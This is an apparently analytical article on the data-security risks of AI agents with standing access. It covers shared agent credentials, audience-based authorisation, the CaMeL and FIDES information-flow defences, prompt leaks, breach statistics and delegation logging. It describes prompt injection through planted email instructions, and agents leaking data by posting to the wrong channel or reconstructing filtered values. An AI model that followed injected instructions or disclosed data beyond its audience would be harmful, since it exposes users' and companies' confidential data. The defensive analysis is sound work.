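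Cursor's product guide *Work with Grok Bot* explains that all of a user's agents share one computer, with the same files, browser logins and command-line credentials. Each agent has its own screen, but the guide warns that the screens are "not security boundaries". Connected apps are also available to every agent the user runs. An agent created for household accounts can therefore use the same files and logins as one created for work, though the user might reasonably expect them to be separate. Deleting an agent doesn't remove its logins from the shared computer, so access can outlast both the task and the agent.

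Cursor keeps the OAuth tokens for connected apps in what is effectively a token vault, but this does not prevent a leak like Mac's, in which an authorised agent put the result in the wrong place. That leak did not require anyone to plant an instruction. An agent with private data and a way to send it can leak the data by accident, so keeping all untrusted content away from the agent protects a company only against attackers.

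An approval step might have prevented this. Mac would presumably have noticed the problem if the agent had asked to post his bank balances to his executive team, unless consent fatigue had already led him to approve requests without reading them.

### Authorisation by audience

In Mac's case the agent chose the wrong channel, but an agent can also disclose data by answering in the channel where someone asked. Kolhe, who works on AI agents at Okta, gives a hypothetical example from an OpenID Foundation white paper. A company's finance chief adds an agent to a Slack channel and connects it with their own credentials. A junior analyst asks about the quarter's compensation budget. The agent finds the budget and a schedule of executive salaries, and its reply shows everyone in the channel what the chief executive earns.

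The services that hold the files asked whether the finance chief could read them, and the answer was yes. None of them asked who would see the reply. OAuth has no step for this, because it assumes that an application returns data to the person who authorised it. (The OAuth standards do use the word "audience", but for the service that a token is meant for.)

Kolhe proposes limiting the agent to data that every recipient may see. If *P(r)* is the set of items that recipient *r* has permission to read, the agent may use only the intersection of these sets for everyone in the channel. For an invented channel of three people, the calculation looks like this:

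| Item | Finance chief | Analyst | Contractor | Agent may use it in the channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compensation budget | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Budget by department | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Executive salaries | Yes | No | No | No |

The system works out which items are permitted before it fetches anything, and gives the agent a token that covers only those items. The salaries never reach the language model, so no question can extract them from it. This seems clearly better than letting the agent read everything and then searching its reply for secrets.

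Kolhe says little about the drawbacks, which are considerable. The contractor's presence prevents the agent from discussing departmental budgets with two people who are both allowed to see them. Each new member can reduce the data that everyone in the channel may see but can never add to it, so an agent in a channel of 300 people may be able to use little beyond the staff handbook. Employees would then be tempted to move the agent to a private chat and paste its answers into the channel themselves.

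The company also has to match each Slack member to their accounts in the file store, the customer database and every other connected service, and keep the matches current. Outside guests may have no such accounts. As Kolhe acknowledges, errors in the underlying permissions also carry over, including forgotten access like Ruth's to the payroll folder.

Slack channels also keep their history, so someone who joins next month can read an answer that the agent wrote for today's members. Disclosures also often come from combining files, which permissions on each file don't prevent. For example, a reader who is allowed to see a department's total pay and the salaries of all but one of its staff can work out the last salary by subtraction.

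Mac's leak shows why the system would need a second check when an agent posts a message. Nobody else in his executive channel had any right to see his bank account, so the intersection would have excluded it. But an agent preparing a private report has good reason to fetch the balances, and it chooses the destination later. To make the second check, the system would have to track where the message's contents came from.

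A simpler rule that works in many cases is for the agent to reply privately to whoever asked, using only what that person may see. The analyst gets the budget, and the finance chief can get the salaries. But other people in the channel don't see the answer, and sharing answers was part of the reason for putting an agent there.

### Information-flow defences

Information-flow control is an older security technique that attaches labels to data and keeps them attached as a program copies and combines the data. A label can record who may read an item or whether an outsider could have written it. Before the program does anything consequential, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. The check does not depend on recognising an attack, so rewording the attack can't get around it.

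CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies this to agents. Suppose Ruth asks her assistant to send the latest quotation to the address in a customer's last email:

1. One language model sees only Ruth's request. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the address, finds the quotation and sends it.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address.
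3. Conventional software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before sending, the software checks whether the policy allows this quotation to go to an address taken from an outsider's email. If not, it refuses or asks Ruth.

An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step, because the model that planned the steps never reads the email. The instruction could still supply a false address, so the final check is necessary.

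CaMeL's protection makes the agent less flexible. If Ruth writes "do whatever the customer asks in this email", the first model can't plan the work without reading the email, and letting it read the email would remove the protection. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the protection. That loss is modest, but it depends on the mix of tasks, and an assistant that spends its nights answering customers' requests would get instructions like Ruth's far more often.

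FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), lets the agent revise its plan as it works. It labels each piece of data for both confidentiality and trustworthiness. Once the planning model has read untrusted text, the system treats its later decisions as untrusted too and can block risky actions. To avoid blocking too much, FIDES can keep a suspect email from the planning model and have a separate model answer a narrow question about it, such as whether it mentions an invoice. The planning model can then use the answer without seeing any instructions in the email. FIDES therefore works poorly on tasks that require the agent to read an outsider's message in full and then act on it.

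Either system could have stopped the failures described above with the right labels. A rule that test-system passwords may not leave the company would have blocked the reply to Dan, however urgent his email sounded. A label that made Mac's balances readable only by Mac would have blocked the Slack post. But somebody has to supply the labels, and most mailboxes have none. If Ruth's employer marked her whole mailbox as readable only by her, the assistant would need her approval for every reply that quoted an email. A looser label would let the assistant send more without her approval, including some of what the company wanted to protect.

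In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) measure the drawbacks of a simpler defence, a filter between the agent and the services it uses. The data owner sets a limit on what any agent may do, and a second policy can tighten that limit for a particular agent. The filter can block a request, restrict a search or remove fields from a reply before the model sees them. Unlike CaMeL and FIDES, it does not track data once the model has read it.

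The researchers tested agents on four models in 3,621 trials, using simulated versions of two workplace systems, Jira and ServiceNow. They counted a failure when protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden action went through. In the main comparison, the failure rate fell from 57.6% without the filter to 0.2% with it. The agents without the filter also had written instructions about their limits, so the difference suggests that such instructions are a weak safeguard.

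The share of requests that the agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%, which is a loss for a company that cares mostly about finished work. Without the filter, though, the agents had used protected data to complete some of those lost tasks. The filter raised the share of tasks completed both usefully and safely by about 22 percentage points.

Millstone and colleagues work for Redpanda, a data company that runs a production version of the filter, but they report its failures. In four final answers, the agent gave an exact protected value that it had never received but had reconstructed from other information. In another trial, an agent learned about hidden records from the number of rows left after filtering. The tests also left out human approval and the production system's controls on write operations, so they provide little evidence about an agent that sends email.

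## Standing access compared with a one-off prompt leak

Before employees connected agents to their mailboxes, many were already pasting company data into chatbots. This is a prompt leak, which happens when someone types, pastes or uploads confidential data into an AI service.

A prompt leak is a disclosure that has already happened, whereas standing access only makes one possible. If Ruth pastes a customer's contract into a chatbot, the company that runs the chatbot has the contract, even if nobody there ever reads it. As long as her AI sales assistant can open her mailbox, a thief, a planted instruction or a mistake could expose her email, but this may never happen.

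Pasting Ruth's contract into a prompt is certain to disclose it, but any harm is doubtful because the recipient is usually a software company with no interest in the contract. Standing access may never lead to a disclosure, but if a thief causes one, harm is likely because the thief wanted the data.

| | Prompt leak | Standing access |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | What the employee submits, from one sentence to a file of thousands of records | Everything the grant covers, including data that arrives later |
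| Duration | A moment to submit; the copy lasts as long as the provider keeps it | Until the access expires or someone revokes it |
| Who triggers the loss | The employee | A thief, an outsider who manipulates the agent, or the agent by mistake |
| Ability to change company data | None | Yes, if the grant includes write permission |
| Evidence left behind | The chat history, plus a browser or network record if the employer keeps one | The grant, plus records of requests that may look like normal work |
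| Means of recall | The provider can delete its copy, but the employer can rarely check | Revocation stops further access but does not recover copied data |

### A simple model of the amount at risk

For standing access, the amount of data at risk depends on how much there was at the start, how fast it grows and how long the access lasts:

reachable records = records at the time of the grant + daily additions × days until revocation

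Suppose Ruth pastes a ten-page contract into a chatbot once. She also connects an agent to a mailbox of 40,000 messages that gains 100 a day, and revokes the access after 60 days. The agent could reach 46,000 messages by then (40,000 + 100 × 60). If a message is about as long as a page, the mailbox holds as much text as 4,600 such contracts.

The new messages make up only 13% of the total. If Ruth revoked the access after 30 days instead, the agent could still have reached 43,000 messages. Early revocation helps mainly by leaving less time for misuse. If the chance of misuse is small and the same every day, halving the duration roughly halves the chance of a loss but barely changes how much is exposed. To reduce the exposure, the company has to limit what the agent can reach. For example, if the mailbox had always grown at the same rate, a filter that hid mail more than 90 days old would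 leave about 9,000 messages within reach at any time.

The model so far counts what somebody could take. To compare it with a paste, multiply each amount by the chance that it ends in misuse. If *p* is that chance for the mailbox over the 60 days and *q* is the chance for each pasted contract, the expected losses are 46,000*p* pages and 10*q* pages. Pasting then becomes the larger risk once employees have pasted more than 4,600 × *p*/*q* contracts. With invented chances, the break-even point varies enormously:

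| Chance of misuse, mailbox | Chance of misuse, each pasted contract | Pasted contracts that equal one mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 460,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 4,600 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 460 |

Page counts are a crude measure of harm. A contract that reveals a planned takeover may do more harm than 46,000 messages about meeting rooms. Averages can also be the same for many small losses and one large loss, though a company may find the large loss much harder to survive.

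### Known prompt leaks

The best-known one-off prompt leak dates from 2023. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) describes one Samsung employee who reportedly uploaded confidential source code while asking ChatGPT to fix a faulty database, and another who shared an entire meeting to get minutes. Samsung banned tools like ChatGPT at work that May, then said the ban was temporary. TechRadar's *Samsung bans ChatGPT use after employee leak* adds that the company feared it could not tell where outside servers held its data or how to delete it.

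More recent cases involve much more data than a ten-page contract. In March 2025, a former contractor for a housing programme in New South Wales uploaded a file of over 12,000 records to ChatGPT. Digital Watch's *Thousands affected by AI-linked data breach in New South Wales* reports that the file included names, addresses and health information, and that the breach affected up to 3,000 people. This single upload held about a quarter as many records as Ruth's mailbox in the example.

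In May 2026, Community Bank, in Pennsylvania, discovered that someone had processed customer data, including names, dates of birth and social security numbers, with an unauthorised AI application. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) presumes that an employee was trying to save time. The bank has not disclosed how many customers were affected or which application was used. In September, an employee of the Japanese fitness company RIZAP uploaded customers' names, health conditions and insurance numbers to an AI service. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *RIZAP Employee Uploads Sensitive Customer Data to External AI Service* (2026), the data was soon deleted and was not used for training.

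None of these accounts reports that a criminal obtained the data, but thieves took and used data in the Drift and Vercel cases. This suggests that *q* is small, though the evidence is weak because a company would have trouble tracing misuse of a pasted customer list back to a chatbot.

A prompt leak can also have legal consequences even if nobody misuses the data. Community Bank's parent company judged the incident material, meaning important enough to investors to require a public filing, because of the volume and sensitivity of the data. It made this judgment even though the bank's operations continued as normal and it expected no material effect on its finances. Wilson Sonsini describes this as the first such filing in the US over unauthorised use of an AI tool. Several law firms soon announced investigations. State laws can also require a company to notify the people affected.

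The Dutch data protection authority takes a similar view of personal data. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches* describes a case in which an employee of a medical practice entered patients' data into a chatbot against the practice's rules. The practice had to treat this as a data breach. A prompt leak of personal data therefore almost certainly has some consequences from the start, whereas an agent whose excessive permissions nobody has misused will usually trigger no such duty.

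### How often employees submit sensitive data

Most measurements come from companies that sell software for detecting these leaks and so have an interest in reporting large numbers. Harmonic Security's *What 22 Million Enterprise AI Prompts Reveal About Shadow AI in 2025* (2026) and Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) both analyse activity at companies that use their products. ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* reports figures from a third vendor, Netskope.

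Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a project by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG. ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools* covers a smaller survey by the National Cybersecurity Alliance and the security company CybSafe.

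| Source | Sample | What counts as sensitive | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic Security | 22.5 million prompts and uploads in the US and UK, 2025 | Types of content such as code, legal text, deal documents and financial projections | 579,113 instances, or about 2.6 per 100 prompts |
| Cyberhaven | Employees at 222 companies, 2025 | Whatever each company's own rules mark as sensitive | 39.7% of interactions |
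| Netskope, in ITPro | Average organisation | Data that broke a data policy | 223 incidents a month |
| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees who use AI | Company information, such as financial, sales or customer data | 48% had uploaded some to a public AI tool |
| CybSafe survey, in ASIS International | 6,500 people in seven countries | The respondent's own judgement | 43% share it with AI tools |

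Cyberhaven's percentage is about 15 times Harmonic's, and much of the gap probably comes from how they define sensitive data. If a company marks every document in its sales folder as sensitive, Cyberhaven counts a paste of any sentence from that folder. It excludes customers that mark all their data as sensitive, but not those that mark nearly all of it. Harmonic instead looks for particular types of content. Its total also includes millions of prompts to translation and design tools, which rarely contain anything sensitive. Without these, its rate would be about 3.5%.

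Even figures from the same vendor vary a lot. Security Boulevard's *Almost 10% of GenAI Prompts Include Sensitive Data* (2025) reports that Harmonic found sensitive data in 8.5% of a sample of prompts from 2024. The title of Harmonic Security's *22% of All Files and 4.37% of Prompts Submitted to GenAI tools* gives the rates for April to June 2025, based on a million prompts and 20,000 files. The samples differ too much to tell whether employees became more careful. The comparison between files and prompts is more useful because both rates come from the same study. A file was about five times as likely as a prompt to contain sensitive data, probably because people upload whole documents without removing the parts the chatbot doesn't need.

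A broad definition also produces a high figure in academic work. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) checked 1,242,109 messages from ChatGPT users against 20 categories of personal disclosure and flagged 428,865 of them, or 35%. Only 1.5% of messages stated the user's age. The flagged messages contained people's disclosures about themselves, so the 35% figure does not measure leaks of company data.

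The survey results are compatible with Harmonic's low rate because they count people rather than prompts. Half of all AI users could have uploaded a confidential file once, even if almost all their other prompts were harmless. The 48% in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues includes 14% who did it only rarely. The researchers think the true share may be higher, since people are reluctant to admit this even anonymously.

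Gillespie and colleagues also found this kind of misuse most common where employers had banned generative AI (67%) and least common where there was no policy (33%). They conclude that bans may not work. But the risk of misuse could also have led to the bans, because a company is more likely to ban chatbots if its staff handle confidential data or have already leaked some.

Some reports treat all use of AI as unapproved use, often called shadow AI. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), a press release, says that employees' use of unapproved AI tripled to 45%. But the underlying report, as quoted in National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026), counts 45% of employees as regular users of AI, "authorized or not". Verizon does rank shadow AI as the third most common non-malicious insider action in its data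 on leaks, with a share four times that of the year before.

### What breach-cost surveys add

The latest annual survey of data breach costs sponsored by IBM covers 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, so it can't show how likely a breach is (IBM, 2026). Of these organisations, 21% had an incident involving an AI model or application, up from 13% a year earlier (IBM, 2025).

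Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* reports that 92% of the organisations with an AI incident lacked proper access controls for AI, such as permissions based on a person's role. This is only limited evidence that missing controls cause breaches, because they were also common where AI was not involved in the breach. Only 40% of all the organisations surveyed had applied access controls to their AI models and data. Even so, organisations with an AI incident lacked controls more often than the survey group as a whole, as expected if missing controls contribute to breaches.

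The survey's cost figures are weak evidence that prompt leaks cost more than misuse of standing access. Breaches involving shadow AI cost $5.39 million on average, compared with $4.37 million for incidents involving compromised applications, APIs or plug-ins connected to AI. But shadow AI includes unapproved agents with access to company accounts, as at Vercel, as well as chatbots, so the first average doesn't cover prompt leaks alone. The second average rests on few cases, since these compromises made up 27% of AI incidents, which would be about 34 organisations.

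Emerging Europe also points out that the sample is not statistical, the researchers extrapolated the costs and organisations reported their own failures. IBM sells identity and security software. The survey is reasonable evidence that connections to AI systems are a common weak point, but it can't show which of the two risks is worse.

Lopez's *Shadow AI-Linked Data Breaches Increase Costs and Insider Incident Losses* describes another survey, in which the average annual cost of insider incidents was $19.5 million for organisations with at least 500 staff. That total includes incidents unrelated to AI, so it is even less useful for comparing standing access with a one-off prompt leak.

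### Is standing access worse?

People who regard standing access as the greater danger can point to how much data it exposes, how that exposure grows, how many people could trigger a loss, and the agent's power to change data.

The argument from volume holds for a mailbox, but it depends on the agent's permissions. An agent that can read only a folder of product brochures exposes much less than the file of 12,000 records from New South Wales. New data adds less to the total than the data already there, though it may be more valuable. If Ruth makes an offer in March, an agent with access to her mailbox could read it within seconds, but a contract pasted into a prompt in January would not reveal it.

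Who triggers the loss matters more. Ruth can look at a contract and decide not to paste it, but she can't make that choice when a thief uses a copied token or a stranger manipulates her agent by email. Training employees to think before they paste therefore does little to protect standing access, beyond discouraging them from connecting agents.

The clearest difference is write permission. An agent with write permission can change a price list, but a chatbot given only a pasted copy cannot.

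#### Revocation and recall

One objection is that a company can revoke standing access but can't recall data someone has pasted into a prompt. This is an advantage of standing access as long as nobody has misused it yet. If Ruth disconnects an agent on day 60 and nobody has copied anything, that grant poses no further danger.

Once a thief has downloaded the mailbox, revoking access protects only later messages. The company is then worse off than if the data had been pasted into a prompt, because an AI provider might agree to delete it and a thief won't. RIZAP's data was apparently deleted soon after the upload, although an outside company usually has to take the provider's word for it.

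A company may also never revoke an agent's access if everyone has forgotten granting it, whereas an employee who pastes a contract into a prompt at least knows they shared it.

#### What providers keep

The harm from pasting data into a prompt depends partly on what the provider does with it. In 2023, according to Gordon, OpenAI could use submissions to ChatGPT to train its models, though it was about to let users opt out and to exempt business subscribers automatically. A provider that promises not to train on a prompt can still keep a copy of it.

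Aphaia, a data protection consultancy, says in its account of the Dutch guidance that most chatbot developers store everything users enter. PPC Land's *Nearly half of enterprise AI runs on personal accounts, study finds* reports that Canadian regulators concluded in May 2026 that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without a retention policy for personal information. That finding does not show how long OpenAI keeps prompts now.

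Stored prompts can also leak from the provider. For about nine hours in March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's chats and exposed some subscribers' payment details, according to GDPRLocal's *AI Data Breach Risks, Cases, and Prevention*. A prompt leak therefore creates a small standing exposure that lasts until the provider deletes the text.

A company's control over submitted data also depends on the type of account. With a business contract, the company can set terms for storage and training and may be able to request deletion. If an employee uses a personal account, the company often can't find out what they submitted. Digital Watch's *EDPS warns Shadow AI creates hidden data protection risks* reports a similar concern from the European Data Protection Supervisor that unauthorised tools may not be covered by a formal data processing agreement.

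Personal accounts are common, although the figures measure different things. Harmonic found that 16.9% of the sensitive instances it detected went through free personal accounts. Cyberhaven found that personal accounts made up 32.3% of ChatGPT use and 58.2% of Claude use at the companies it monitored. Netskope found that 47% of AI users use a personal account at least some of the time.

#### Frequency

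The most serious objection is that prompt leaks are far more common than thefts through agents. Netskope's average organisation would have 446 incidents in two months. If each incident leaked a ten-page contract, the total would almost reach the break-even point of 460 in the last row of the model's table, which assumes that a paste is ten times as likely to end in misuse as a connected mailbox. In the top quarter of organisations, the figure was 2,100 a month, or 4,200 in two months, which is close to the 4,600 needed if a paste and a connected mailbox are equally likely to end in misuse.

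Both comparisons set a whole organisation's pastes against one mailbox. A company where 100 employees have connected their mailboxes would need about 100 times as many pastes to reach the same point. Comparing the risks for one person is fairer. Cyberhaven estimates that the average employee enters sensitive data into AI tools once every three days, or 20 times in 60 days. If Ruth pasted a ten-page contract each time, she would disclose 200 pages, compared with the 46,000 her agent could reach. Each paste would have to be 230 times as likely to end in misuse as her mailbox connection for the two expected losses to match.

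She could paste more often than that. According to a vendor's report covered by People Matters, users paste corporate data into AI tools 3.8 times a day, about 11 times Cyberhaven's rate. But "corporate data" is broader than sensitive data and could include the text of a published advertisement. Even at that rate, a paste would have to be about 20 times as likely to end in misuse.

Standing access seems more dangerous than a prompt leak when an employee's agent can read a whole mailbox or customer database, unless the access is very unlikely to be misused. Prompt leaks are the greater danger at a company where few people have connected agents and many use personal chatbot accounts. The comparison also depends on the type of harm. A company that mainly fears having to notify customers has more reason to worry about employees pasting data into chatbots, because the duty to notify can arise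 even if nobody steals the data.

### When exposure and disclosure overlap

Many AI products involve both standing access and repeated disclosure, so a company can't always treat them as separate problems.

An agent's language model often runs on another company's servers, so the agent has to send the text of Ruth's emails to the model provider each time it acts on them. If it processes all 100 new messages a day in the example mailbox, it will have disclosed 6,000 messages to the provider after 60 days. The agent could still read the 40,000 older messages but hasn't yet done so. If Ruth then revokes its access, she protects those older messages, but this doesn't delete the provider's copies of the 6,000.

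These transfers are disclosures that happen without anyone choosing each message, though they are not leaks if the employer has agreed to them and the provider keeps to the terms. An employee who would never paste a colleague's medical certificate into a chatbot may have an agent that sends it to the chatbot's provider overnight. A company can limit this exposure by having the agent retrieve fewer messages, negotiating a short storage period or running the model on its own servers. Only retrieving fewer messages also reduces what the agent sends to a model it has been tricked into misusing, and none of these measures narrows the token's permissions.

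A chatbot with a connector switched on works differently. If Ruth asks it for a recipe, it doesn't need to open her mailbox and may disclose nothing. If she asks what a customer said about delivery dates, it searches her mail and brings some messages into the chat. Her question contains no confidential data, but the search may disclose a lot of it, and she may not know beforehand which messages it will find.

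Removing Claude's connector leaves the retrieved messages in old chats. Ruth therefore has to withdraw the grant in her Google account to end access to the mailbox, and also delete the old chats to remove the copied messages.

An assistant with long-term memory can turn a single paste into a lasting exposure. Suppose Ruth pastes a confidential discount into a chat in March, and the assistant saves the figure for later use. In June, it might include the discount in a draft to a different customer. Someone who hijacked her session could also ask the assistant what it remembered. Ruth has no grant to revoke, because the assistant no longer needs access to the original document.

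Deleting that document, or even the chat, may not remove all the data. Emerging Europe warns that cached prompts and embeddings (numerical versions of text used for searching) can outlive the record they came from. An assistant with a connector may also retain facts from emails it can no longer open. A company that revokes an agent's access should therefore ask the vendor how to delete the agent's memory and search index.

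A pasted password or API key turns a prompt leak into standing access for anyone who finds it. Harmonic detected 5,903 exposed credentials in 2025, about 1% of the instances of sensitive data it found. Access keys were a particular problem in coding tools, where they made up 12.8% of the sensitive data that employees sent. A one-line key may open an entire database. It is also one of the few pasted items a company can effectively recall, because replacing the key makes every copy useless.

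## Tracing an action to an agent and a grant

Attribution means establishing which agent performed a logged action, for whom and under which grant. A company needs this information to know which leaked key to replace or which grant to withdraw. Suppose a mail log shows that Ruth's account opened 900 messages at 3 am. Her AI sales assistant may have been preparing for a meeting, a second agent that she connected last year and forgot may have been indexing her mail, or a thief may have been using a copied token. If the log contains only Ruth's name, the company can't tell from it which of these happened.

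An investigator may have three separate questions about those 900 messages:

- Which application opened them? The company needs to know this to cut off the right connection.
- Which run of the agent opened them? The assistant may run every night, and several copies may work at once.
- Which instruction was the agent carrying out, and who gave it? Without this, nobody can judge whether the job needed 900 messages.

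### Impersonation and delegation

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes two ways for one program to act for somebody else. In impersonation, an agent receives some of the rights of a user, say Ruth, and the service cannot distinguish it from her. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service can identify both Ruth and the agent that represents her.

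The difference is visible inside a self-contained token, which consists of named values called claims. An impersonation token for Ruth's mail might contain these claims, leaving out the issuer and the expiry time:

```
{
  "sub": "ruth@example.com",
  "aud": "https://mail.example.com",
  "scope": "mail.read"
}
```

The `sub` claim identifies the person whose account it is, and `aud` the service that should accept the token. A delegation token has one more claim, `act`, short for actor:

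```
{
  "sub": "ruth@example.com",
  "aud": "https://mail.example.com",
  "scope": "mail.read",
  "act": { "sub": "sales-assistant" }
}
```

To get a delegation token, a program sends the authorisation server one token that identifies Ruth and another that identifies the agent. If it sends only Ruth's, the server can only issue an impersonation token. Even if it sends both, the server may issue a token that doesn't identify the agent, because the standard lets each server follow its own policy. The `act` claim only identifies the agent and doesn't narrow the token's scopes or shorten its lifetime, so a delegation token can be just as over-privileged as an impersonation token.

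South argues that delegation should replace impersonation, because services often cannot distinguish an agent's actions from its user's. This is true of an agent in a logged-in browser. An ordinary OAuth connection is better, even without an `act` claim, because the sales assistant presented its own client identifier when Ruth approved the connection. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, recommend using this existing identifier, with the agent's identity in the `client_id` claim and the user's in `sub`. If the token has no readable claims, the service can ask the authorisation server for the same details.

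Either way, the service has to copy the agent's identity into its log, or an investigator will never see it. What a log could contain depends on how the agent connects:

| Connection | Person | Application | Run of the agent | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged-in browser | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shared API key | No | Only if no other application uses the key | No | No |
| OAuth token with a client identifier | Yes | Yes | No, if all runs share the identifier | No |
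| Token with an `act` claim | Yes | Yes | Only if the claim identifies the run | No |

### Why ordinary logs can't identify the instruction

Mishra and Sharad (2026) address the last column in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*. They prove that ordinary logs and traces cannot, in general, show under which delegation an action occurred. A trace records which requests caused which others. They use "delegation" to mean authority that a person or service gives an agent and that can outlast any single run. In their examples, a delegation covers one assignment, such as summarising the quarter's sales, so a single OAuth grant may cover hundreds of delegations. Mishra and Sharad both work at Splunk, a Cisco-owned company that sells software for collecting and searching logs, so they have an interest in showing that existing logs fall short.

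Their example has six events, produced by one agent with two delegations at the same time. Suppose Ruth has asked the agent to update a quotation and to report on a late delivery. The agent works in Google Drive, Slack and Confluence, a system for shared company documents. The first three columns below are what the company has on record, and the last two are different accounts of what happened:

| Event | Logged action | Trace | First account | Second account |
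|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a file in Drive | A | Quotation | Delivery |
| 2 | Read messages in Slack | B | Delivery | Delivery |
| 3 | Read another file in Drive | A | Quotation | Quotation |
| 4 | Read a page in Confluence | B | Delivery | Quotation |
| 5 | Post a message in Slack | B | Delivery | Delivery |
| 6 | Write a file in Drive | A | Quotation | Quotation |

Both accounts fit the records. The choice between them matters if the file in event 1 is a confidential price list. The job that posted to Slack opened the list only in the second account, in which case the Slack message may contain the prices.

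The second account differs from Mishra and Sharad's. They group the events first by trace and then by whether they took place in Drive, but these groupings are identical because the three Drive events are the three events in trace A. The slip does not affect the proof, which works for any two different ways of dividing the events. If each job has at least one event, there are 62 ways to divide the six events between the two jobs (2⁶ − 2), and the records fit all 62.

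The second account can split each trace between two jobs without contradicting the traces, because a trace follows cause and effect, which can differ from authority. One run of the agent could work on both jobs and produce a single trace, while a job that reads several files in parallel could produce a separate trace for each file. Mishra and Sharad give another example with five events across Google Docs and Slack, each in its own trace. Grouping the events by time gives one job, by tool two, and by trace five.

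The proof itself is short. Let *E* be the events, *C* the causal links between them and *A* their logged details, such as the user, the tool and the time. Let *R* be the true list of which event belonged to which delegation. Logging keeps the first three and drops the fourth:

record(*E*, *C*, *A*, *R*) = (*E*, *C*, *A*)

*R* does not appear on the right, so two different versions of *R* produce the same record, and nobody can tell from the record which version is true.

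This result depends on the assumption that no logged field encodes the delegation. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption, so the result matters only to the extent that the assumption is realistic, which it seems to be for most of the connections in the earlier table. The proof also rules out only certainty about which job caused the events. It assumes the same events under either job, but in practice an agent is more likely to open a price list when its job is about quotations. An investigator who finds a price from the list in the Slack message has good evidence for the second account, even though the log alone cannot confirm it.

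#### If the log includes the application's identifier

A log that records the application's identifier helps in some cases. If Ruth had given the quotation to one agent and the delivery report to another, the identifiers would show which of the six events belonged to each job. The company can usually find the grant from the identifier and Ruth's name, so it could withdraw the right grant at 3 am without knowing why the agent opened the messages. But in the example both jobs went to the same agent under the same grant, so all six events would have the same identifier.

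Token identifiers could narrow an investigation further. Kasselman and colleagues advise services to log an identifier or a hash (a short fingerprint) of each token instead of the token itself. If the agent obtained a new token for every job, investigators could use these identifiers to tell the jobs apart. But if an assistant uses one access token for all its work over an hour, investigators can only trace an action to that hour.

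Mishra and Sharad argue that it isn't enough to label every event with a session number instead, because agents on different systems create separate sessions for the same job, and an agent that retries a failed step may start a new session. They add that a session number doesn't link a helper agent's work back to the original job.

### A gateway that records the delegation

Mishra and Sharad's remedy is to record the delegation when the agent acts, so that nobody has to reconstruct it afterwards. They place a gateway, a piece of software that handles every tool call, between the agent and its tools. For Ruth's two jobs it would work like this:

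1. Ruth gives the agent a job. The gateway authenticates her and creates an identifier for this delegation.
2. The agent calls a tool, for example to open a Drive file. The gateway intercepts the call and attaches the identifier.
3. The gateway translates the call into a common vocabulary. "Get" and "download" both become "read", so one search can cover Drive, Slack and Confluence.
4. It writes a record with the time, the person, the agent, the tool, the action and the delegation identifier. If a call arrives without an identifier, the gateway marks it as unbound instead of guessing.
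5. If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, that part gets its own identifier, with a link to the original.

The gateway doesn't need to read prompts or file contents, which limits how much confidential data the new records contain. An investigator can retrieve everything that happened under one delegation with a single search. In one of Mishra and Sharad's examples, a user asks for a summary of fourth-quarter sales. The agent reads a sales spreadsheet, searches the customer database, opens a table of employees' pay and shares a detailed breakdown in a large Slack channel. In ordinary logs, these appear as four unrelated events in different systems. A shared identifier links them, so the investigator can see that a request about sales led the agent to the pay table.

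#### How well it worked

Mishra and Sharad simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, and ran each of three types of job 3,000 times. They tried to recover each delegation's events with three older methods: grouping by trace, grouping by time, and a combination that also took account of the user, the agent and the tool. The table gives the median share of a delegation's events that each method found, with the 5th percentile in brackets to show how the method did on its hardest cases.

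| Method | Parallel reads in several tools | Several cooperating agents | Repeated attempts after failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 6% (3%) | 100% (50%) | 4% (3%) |
| Time | 100% (79%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (68%) |
| Combination | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |

These figures follow the paper's table of results. Its text attributes the 79% to the combination, so one of the two is wrong.

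The combination scores 100% here, but this measure ignores any events a method wrongly includes, so a method that put the whole day's events in one group would also score 100%. Mishra and Sharad show the problem with a second measure, the number of groupings that remained possible. For the combination, the median ranged from 1,107 to 107,718, depending on the type of job. They don't report how many of the events in a typical group belonged to another delegation, which would probably be more useful to an investigator.

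The gateway has no row because the correct answers came from its own records, which guarantees it a score of 100%. The simulation therefore measures only how badly the older methods do. The gateway's perfect score also covers only calls that pass through it, which the simulation set at about 80% of all calls.

A smaller trial with real tool calls, which produced about 70,000 events, gives some idea of the overhead. The gateway's fields increased the average record from 341 to 588 bytes, and 95% of calls took at most 0.29 milliseconds longer. A million calls a day would need about 247 megabytes of extra storage daily, which is trivial for most companies, though Mishra and Sharad expect the overhead to rise at full scale. They also estimate that typical investigations would take 1 to 3 search steps instead of 6 to 14, but this comes from their own outlines of the searches, not from watching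 analysts work.

#### What the gateway misses

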